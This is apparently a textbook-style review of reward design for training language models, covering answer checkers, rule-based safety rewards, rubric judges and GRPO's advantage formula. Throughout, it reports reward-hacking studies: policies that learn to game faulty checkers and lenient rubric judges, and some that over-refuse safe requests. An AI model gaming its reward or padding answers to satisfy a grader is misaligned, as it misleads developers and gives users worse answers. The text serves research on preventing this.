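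R1's last reinforcement learning stage used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. The stage raised R1's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 62.1% to 87.6%, but its competition maths score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The stage also included more reasoning training, so the preference-based rewards may not explain the whole gain in chat.

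### How often checkers are wrong

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, and the four checkers tested still accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two of the checkers were configurations of the same library, but they disagreed on about half of the cases. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the library's default settings, and these should be easy to fix. The variants are less common in models' responses than in the test, so the rates don't measure how many correct responses a real training run would lose.

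*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* tests checkers on a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model used as the checker wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. *TinyV* (2025) traces wrongful rejections mainly to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer, and reports that training works better when a small model corrects them.

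*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of responses, but easier for policies to exploit during training. The counts above show the opposite for accuracy, so that result evidently depends on the model and the data. Rules produced more false negatives as policies became stronger, so rules that worked for an earlier model may need revision.

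### What checker errors do to training

Training usually still works when a checker's errors are random. Correct responses still score higher on average than wrong ones, so the updates point the right way, but learning is slower. Real checkers, however, make the same mistakes every time, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters with deliberately faulty checkers, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true answer. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the policy stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. False positives were more harmful. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true one, almost every response was passing by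 about step 50. The rewards then differed too little for the policy to learn much from them, and accuracy stopped improving.

In another test, the checker accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its responses with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, so accuracy levelled off below its potential. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code and making up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer could cause a collapse, even though it made fewer errors than one that accepted them evenly and caused only a plateau.

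*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that errors in a real test suite did much less damage. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks from MBPP, a public dataset with about three tests per task, and trained a second version on the same tasks with about a hundred tests each. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the version trained with more tests was only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

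Zhang examined all 2,821 responses that the weaker tests accepted and the larger set rejected. About 48% were verifiably wrong programs. Many of the rest reflected problems with the test suites, since the larger set also has faulty tests. The share of rewarded false positives was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and the untrained model wrote the same wrong programs. Training apparently rewarded mistakes the model already made and didn't teach it to look for new ones.

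The two results may differ because only one involved a trick that works across many prompts. "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum, whereas a program that wrongly passes three tests for one task does not help with the next. A stronger policy trained for longer might find a more general trick, such as tampering with the tests, so Zhang's result is only modestly reassuring. Zhang also shows that developers can find many of the weak spots before training. Sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them predicted where the false rewards would fall, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Better scores after training are weaker evidence that a checker is sound, since even random rewards have produced large gains on a maths test.

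### Right answers from bad reasoning

Even a perfect answer check gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training favours sound reasoning anyway, because it reaches the right answer more often. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and half of a policy's responses use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6, so a sound response has an average advantage of 0.3 and an unsound one −0.3. Wen and colleagues prove that, under GRPO, the average advantage is positive for sound responses and negative for unsound ones whenever sound reasoning is more likely to be right and the group of responses is large enough.

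But in the example, a quarter of the right answers come from unsound reasoning. The optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct responses, so a policy trained until it is always right would still use unsound reasoning a quarter of the time. Wen and colleagues expect unsound reasoning to succeed less often as training goes on. That could happen if a lucky shortcut on one problem fails on the next, but unsound reasoning could also succeed more often if training selects the shortcuts that keep working.

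The evidence is mixed on whether training with these rewards improves a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training, counting a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The trained model did better for every K up to 1,024. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses that were correct and also had reasoning consistent with the answer rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. In one response, the reasoning arrived at −11 but the boxed answer was 10, which was correct. When a language model also ranked the correct responses by the quality of their reasoning, the share that were both correct and consistent rose to 54.7%. Both papers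 relied on other language models to judge the reasoning, and reasoning can be consistent with a correct answer but still contain errors.

### Why a 1-or-0 reward favours guessing

Suppose the policy doesn't know an answer and can either guess or write "I don't know". With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.10 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Guessing wins whenever it has any chance at all. If a wrong answer instead costs c points and "I don't know" still scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive only if

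$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The table gives the average reward for answering.

| Chance of being right | Wrong answer scores 0 | Wrong answer scores −1 | Wrong answer scores −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if the penalty is 3, it should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The developer has to base the penalty on how much harm a wrong answer does. Too high a penalty would teach a policy to decline questions it could usually answer.

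The penalty only works if the policy sometimes abstains and the checker recognises it. If the policy always attempts an answer, lowering the score for a wrong one from 0 to −1 doubles the gap between right and wrong, which has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 56%, so the policy would learn to abstain on some questions it was more likely than not to get right.

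A pass/fail reward also doesn't depend on how confident the response sounds. "It is certainly 1912" and "it is probably 1912" get the same score, so the reward doesn't encourage calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. One remedy is to ask the model for the probability q that its answer is right, then subtract (q − 1)² from the reward if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The average penalty is lowest when q matches how often the model is right. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average by saying 60% and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

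### Rules that a language model applies

Some rules are clear to a person but hard to program. For example, no text-matching program could reliably apply the rule "A refusal should not be judgemental". *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI turned rules like this into a reward. When instructions were vague, some human raters had favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

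The method breaks a safety policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true of a response. Combinations of propositions define whether a response is ideal, less good or unacceptable, and their probabilities serve as extra features. The total reward adds a weighted sum of all these features to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

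$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i$$

Suppose a user asks for something the policy should refuse. The helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a response that complies, 0.5 to a polite refusal and 0.4 to a judgemental one. The rules add weights of 2 for refusing, −1 for being judgemental and −2 for complying. If the grader gives every proposition a probability of 0 or 1, correctly, the totals are 2.5 for the polite refusal, 1.4 for the judgemental one and 0 for compliance, which is the order the rules require.

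The researchers fitted the weights to about 6,700 prompts, each with four machine-written responses whose correct order followed from the rules. The loss for a better response a and a worse one b is max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)), which is zero when a's reward R(a) is at least 1 higher than b's. Each type of request had only about 20 weights, so fitting took a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts.

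They compared three policies trained with PPO, and people who didn't know which policy had written each response judged the results.

| Reward used in training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it treats an unsafe response and a needless refusal as equally bad. A developer who cared mainly about safety would prefer the human data. The lead over the helpfulness-only policy is small given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, and only 70 of the prompts should have been refused. The difference was clearer on 790 other prompts flagged as unsafe, where an outside safety classifier rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's responses safe,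 compared with 95.2% with the rules and 98.8% with human data. The human data may also have been a weak baseline. In an early run, it had too few examples that penalized needless refusals, and the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation until the researchers fixed the data.

DeepSeek and OpenAI both call their rewards rule-based, but a program applies DeepSeek's rules and a language model applies OpenAI's. An answer check returns the same result every time, and a developer can trace a mistake to a line of code. OpenAI's grader estimates probabilities, and its accuracy on the labelled responses ranged from 44% for the smallest model tested to 94% for the largest. With smaller graders, the trained policies refused more safe requests. OpenAI also adds the rule score to a helpfulness score, so a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh a broken rule, which a pass/fail check would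 not allow.

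## Grading with rubrics and model judges

OpenAI's safety rules could share one short list of propositions because every refusal has to meet the same standards. Most open-ended tasks have no common list, since a good answer about chest pain covers different points from a good answer about a late assignment. Developers therefore give each prompt its own rubric, usually written by a language model. A judge scores each response against the rubric, and the scores combine into a reward.

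### From criteria to a reward

Take the student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. A rubric for this prompt might have three criteria: the reply proposes a date for handing in the work (weight 3), acknowledges the delay (weight 2) and gives a reason (weight 1). The judge sets c to 1 for each criterion the response meets and to 0 for the others, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

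$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose one response proposes a date and does nothing else, while another acknowledges the delay and gives a reason but proposes no date. Each scores 3/6, so training favours neither. If the developer raises the last weight from 1 to 2, the scores become 3/7 and 4/7, and the second response scores higher. The weights determine how much meeting one criterion makes up for missing another, so a developer who picks them by feel decides many comparisons between responses without looking at any of them.

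An answer check is a rubric with a single criterion, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They call the weighted sum of criterion scores explicit aggregation. In the alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The developer no longer has to choose numerical weights, but can't see how the judge weighs the criteria against each other.

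### Two experiments in favour of rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from a reference answer, with seven or eight criteria on average, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge. Compared with training on a plain 1–10 rating, training on implicit rubric scores gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

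A smaller experiment, with training and test prompts both from HealthBench, helps to show where the gain comes from.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

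Grading with a reference answer alone, or with a rubric written without one, added about 8 points, and a rubric built from a reference answer added 12. The paper says that even its weakest rubric variant significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points. The weights mattered less than one might expect from the late-assignment example. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about pitfalls made no difference, perhaps because a model has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make.

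GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench tests, so some of the gain could come from the policy learning what this judge accepts. That can't explain the better results on multiple-choice questions, though.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to label preference pairs for DPO. For each of 130,000 user requests, a 72-billion-parameter model used responses of varying quality to write a checklist of the ways a response could fail. The same model then scored new responses on each item from 0 to 100. If a program could check an item, such as whether the text contains a given word, the researchers averaged the program's result with the model's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on them.

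The first two tests in the table measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two use more general requests.

| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge without checklists | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
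| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only signal that improved the model on all of these tests and on a fifth, IFEval. But the paper's title overstates the result, since the reward model did far better on AlpacaEval. The comparison with the same judge without a checklist is stronger evidence, because little else changes. When a user wanted a greeting translated into Spanish, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages without a checklist, but 95.2 and 0 with one.

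Rubrics can also supplement an answer check by grading the reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning. It also reports a result in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Judges that reason before they score

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a generative reward model writes an assessment before it scores a response or chooses between responses. It can use the assessment to redo a calculation or look for a missing step, and a developer can read it to see what went wrong. But generating text for every verdict makes it slower and more expensive.

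Developers can train such a judge on human preferences by rewarding it when it picks the response people preferred. As with an answer check in maths, the judge can earn the reward by picking the right response for a bad reason. *EnGRICH* (2026) therefore also scores the judge's critique. One model reads the task and both responses and lists one to five decisive points about them. A second model, which isn't shown the judge's final choice, checks how the critique deals with those points. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a rubric for the instruction, and a judge gives a rationale and a yes or no for each criterion.

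Developers of released models have begun to use graders of this kind. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese companies, among the models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria. DeepSeek-V4's developers report using a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, and rubric-guided training data. GLM-5's developers grade chat and role-play on qualities such as creativity, coherence and consistency over a long dialogue. The survey calls these practices only partially documented, so it's hard to tell how much they contribute to the finished models.

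### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two and picks the better. For 16 responses to a prompt, pointwise judging takes 16 calls. Comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 to run each pair in both orders. Comparing each response with one fixed alternative takes fewer calls than comparing every pair, but the result then depends on which alternative the developer picked.

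*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score J as the response's true quality plus a bias B and random noise ε:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

Averaging repeated scores reduces noise but not bias. Averaging 25 independent scores cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth. A bias that is the same for every response is harmless, because it cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. The harmful biases are those the policy can exploit by changing how it writes, such as a preference for length, flattery or assurances that the answer is correct.

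Viswanathan and colleagues took 25 scores for every checklist item. Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, while training each model took about three. Taking five scores per item cut grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, but gains on difficult, ambiguous instructions became less consistent.

Pairwise judges can also have a position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second). Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 70% of the time. If the policy's new response always comes first, its win rate will be 70% instead of 50%. Shuffling the order brings the average back to 50%, but position still influences each verdict, which adds noise. Asking in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes this preference but requires twice as many judgments. A developer can treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

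Ties are more common with pointwise rubrics than with pairwise judging. The rubric for the late assignment allows only seven scores, and once most of the policy's responses meet all three criteria, those responses all score 1 and training can't learn from differences between them. A pairwise judge might still tell them apart, but a judge that has to choose will also pick a winner when there is no real difference. Pairwise judging is also not necessarily more accurate, as the tests of Direct Advantage Regression showed.

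### Two ways to earn marks without a better answer

Suppose one criterion in the rubric for the late assignment requires the reply to acknowledge the delay and propose a date. A careless judge might accept a reply that only acknowledges the delay. A perfect judge would notice the missing date, but it would still give full marks to a reply with an invented family emergency, because the rubric requires a reason but doesn't require it to be true.

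Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and had three frontier models from different companies regrade the responses. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each subject.

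Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. GPT-4o-mini's errors fell into three groups of similar size: it credited responses that met only part of a criterion, that merely implied the required point, or that covered the right topic without making the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

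Using a better judge did not make up for the rubric's flaws. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when grading without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out, so a long answer full of relevant-sounding claims could score well.

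Conciseness dropped the most, so how bad the decline is depends partly on how much one minds long answers. The loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and the panel consists of language models, which could share mistakes. They also found that rubric structure correlates with poor answers, but did not test whether one causes the other. Still, the result weakens the case from HealthBench, where 76% of the rubric weight also rewards responses for containing something. The medical run with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench's rubrics until the end, while judges without rubrics preferred the starting model's answers to the same questions.

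Better judges usually cost more, so a developer may train against a cheaper one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this over a long run by training an 8-billion-parameter model against GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much regraded the model's answers to separate test questions. In medicine, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score dropped 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. If the stronger judge were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have kept rising with the training judge's.

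A judge related to the one used in training may miss much of the damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares how two judges rate a model trained on rubrics, reporting changes from the untrained model in points. The judges are DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge.

| Judge | Coverage of rubric items | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
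| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 | −28.1 |
| Doubao-lite | +17.7 | −8.2 |

The two judges disagreed more after training. Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 27.5% of the physicians' positive criteria for the untrained model, and 44% to 46% for the trained models. Doubao-lite may be the more lenient judge, but training evidently also moved the policy towards answers that Doubao-lite overrates. This risk is even greater when a policy judges its own answers, because a false belief that leads it to write a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer.

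### Better rubrics and more varied judges

The simplest repair is to add the missing criterion. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, stay on topic and suit its context. This works for failures that somebody has noticed. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find failures before training by simulating how a policy might exploit a rubric, then repairing the rubric to detect the resulting defects. Neither approach covers habits that appear only after training starts. For those, Mahmoud and colleagues point to methods that update the rubric during training, for example by comparing pairs of responses to find new criteria.

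Reference answers help a model judge check facts. A judge without information about a drug's correct dose can't identify a wrong dose in a confident answer, but it can compare the answer with an expert's. Gunjal and colleagues got better results with references, which supports this. However, any error in a reference becomes part of the reward.

Yang and colleagues keep the rubric fixed but drop a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each step, using the same subset for all responses to a prompt so that their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then no longer rewarded every time. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time, so a variant drops similar criteria as a block.

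Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Science scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak. The ordinary run had peaked at 67.5% in science, so stopping it in time would have helped more than dropout did.

To find the right moment to stop training, a developer can occasionally have a stronger judge regrade responses. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no judge. They have the policy write responses after seeing the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The test can't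 reveal a missing criterion, because it measures only progress towards the rubric.

Judges from different model families are less likely to all miss the same fault, and a program can accurately count things that every language model counts badly. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also chooses a grader for each prompt. An agent built on GPT-5 searches a library of graders. If none is suitable, it downloads a reward model from the public repository Hugging Face or writes a program, such as an answer check for maths or a standard overlap measure for translation. The system checks each new grader before adding it to the library.

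The RLAR paper trains two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat. Its headline gains of 10.4% and 61.9% are relative to the same models before this training.

| Grader used in training | Llama-3.1-8B, average score | Qwen3-8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 judges every response | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Graders chosen by hand for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
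| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR leads the GPT-5 judge by less than two points, so the stronger argument for RLAR is that it uses fewer resources. A full run took 23.7 million tokens of paid model use and 72 GPU hours, compared with about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU hours with GPT-5 as the judge. The policy trained with the GPT-5 judge gave longer answers and did better on chat, but GPT-5 also graded the chat test, which may have favoured that policy.

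Three Qwen policies, each trained against a single reward model, scored zero on a school maths test because they used the answer format of a different test. Matching graders to tasks avoided this failure. In a separate test on 400 items from RewardBench 2, an agent that picked a reward model for each item got 90.4% right, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 78.4% for a random choice. The agent relies partly on publishers' descriptions of their own reward models, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated or dishonest description could mislead it.

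## Scoring responses against others from the same prompt

Training has to convert a grader's scores into update weights, whether the scores come from a rubric, a reward model or a unit test. GRPO does this by comparing each response's score with those of other responses the policy wrote to the same prompt. How the scores are compared affects what training maximises, even if the grader stays the same.

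### The algorithm

In the version that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, the current policy writes a group of G responses to a prompt, and a grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each response's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response i gets the advantage A_i. The policy then takes one or more steps to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,(u_{i,t}-\log u_{i,t}-1)\Big]$$

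where |y_i| is the number of tokens in the response and u is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained one. The clipped part comes from PPO. The part multiplied by β estimates the KL penalty. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts it straight into the objective, which keeps it out of the advantages.

The DeepSeek researchers used β = 0.04 and took only one step per batch, so ρ was always 1 and clipping had no effect. Training raised their model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on school maths and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition maths.

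Basic GRPO has no critic to score individual tokens, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a response contains a mistake but reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end after it.

The table applies the formula to three groups of four responses, using the fitted job-offer scores (0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C). The standard deviation is calculated with G as the divisor.

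| Group | Mean score | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C, C | 0.50 | +1.00 | | −1.00 |
| A, B, B, C | 1.01 | −0.03 | +0.83 | −1.62 |
| A, B, B, B | 1.39 | −1.73 | +0.58 | |

A's score is the same in all three groups, but training raises A's probability in the first, barely changes it in the second and lowers it sharply in the third. "Better" here means better than the policy's current responses to this prompt. An accurate critic would have the same effect, because its prediction also rises as the policy improves. A moving standard therefore doesn't by itself change the objective.

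### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response it is applied to. The group mean breaks this condition slightly, because it includes the response's own reward. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, avoids the problem by using the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, b_i. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show, the two differ only by a constant factor:

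$$r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

In the group A, B, B, C, the answers other than A average 1.013, so A's advantage under RLOO is −0.023. Subtracting the full group's mean instead gives three quarters of that. The expected gradient therefore keeps its direction but shrinks by the same factor, which a higher learning rate can offset. This assumes that each reward depends only on its own response, since a reward that also depends on the rest of the group can change the gradient's direction.

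Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the gaps between rewards irrelevant, so a group with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 gets the same advantages as one with 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49. It also multiplies each prompt's whole update by a different number, which gives more weight to prompts whose responses get similar scores.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can help when a reward model's scores are bunched together. Razin and colleagues found that training is slow with such a reward, and the division cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores. But it also magnifies noise. If a rubric judge gives four equally good responses scores that differ by a hundredth, the advantages will be as large as if the responses differed in quality.

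### The size of an update when rewards are right or wrong

Suppose a right response gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and k of the G responses are right. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a right response an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and a wrong one −√(k/(G − k)).

Let g_i be the gradient of log π(y_i|x), the direction that makes response i more likely, and let ḡ_right and ḡ_wrong be its averages over the right and wrong responses. Leaving aside clipping, the penalty and the length divisor, the update is

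$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i\,g_i=\frac1G\left[k\sqrt{\tfrac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar g_{\text{right}}-(G-k)\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\right]=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{right}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

The coefficient is the standard deviation itself. Without the division, it would be the standard deviation squared.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Coefficient | Coefficient without the division |
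|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |

With the division, a group with one right answer gets 66% of the coefficient of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without it. Bay and Yearick call the coefficient the length of the update, which is slightly imprecise because the difference between ḡ_right and ḡ_wrong also varies in length from prompt to prompt.

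### What the division makes training maximise

Let p be the policy's chance of answering a given prompt correctly. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms maximise an increasing function of p, averaged over prompts, and differ only in which function they use.

The plain policy gradient, known as REINFORCE, maximises p itself. In a very large group, GRPO follows the same gradient divided by the true standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)). Since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), this gives

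$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

In rejection sampling, the developer samples several responses from the policy and uses supervised fine-tuning to train it on only the correct ones. The average of ∇ log π over correct responses is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p, where p is the probability that the policy answers correctly. The update matches this gradient exactly if the developer keeps sampling until they have a fixed number of correct responses. If the number of attempts is fixed instead, the match is only approximate, because some groups contain no correct responses.

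The table shows how much a small increase in p raises each objective, relative to the effect of the same increase for a prompt the policy gets right half the time.

| Method | Objective for each prompt | At p = 5% | At p = 50% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Rejection sampling | roughly log p | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

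Suppose a model has limited capacity and can improve either a hard prompt from 5% to 10% or a medium one from 50% to 56%. REINFORCE favours the medium prompt because improving it adds more correct answers. GRPO's objective rises by 0.19 for the hard prompt and 0.12 for the medium one, so it favours the hard prompt, as does rejection sampling. GRPO's objective would also rise by 0.19 if an easy prompt improved from 90% to 95%, the change that rejection sampling favours least. GRPO therefore favours both hard and easy prompts over medium ones, so describing it as favouring hard problems is misleading.

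Davis and Recht warn against overstating these differences. If the policy is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly and training finds the best policy, all three objectives have the same optimum, which is always answering correctly. They are also equivalent when there is only one prompt. The choice matters when prompts compete for the model's capacity or when training stops early, and both usually happen in practice. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. They also point out that none of the methods can start learning to answer a question if neither the model nor the developer can produce a right answer to it.

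The arcsine result holds in the limit of large groups, and changing the group size also changes the objective. In a group of two or three, every mix of right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it scales all these mixed groups by the same constant. By Davis and Recht's formula, GRPO with groups this small maximises p itself. With groups of eight, an increase in p at 5% counts about 1.3 times as much as the same increase at 50%, compared with 2.3 times in the limit.

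### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and the length of responses

GRPO's objective also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this biases training towards short responses when the policy is right and long ones when it is wrong. A short correct answer is reinforced more per token than a long one, and a long incorrect answer is penalised less per token than a short one.

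The paper's remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops the division by the standard deviation and replaces the length divisor with a fixed number, such as the maximum response length. The result is the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline, so for right-or-wrong rewards Dr. GRPO maximises p itself.

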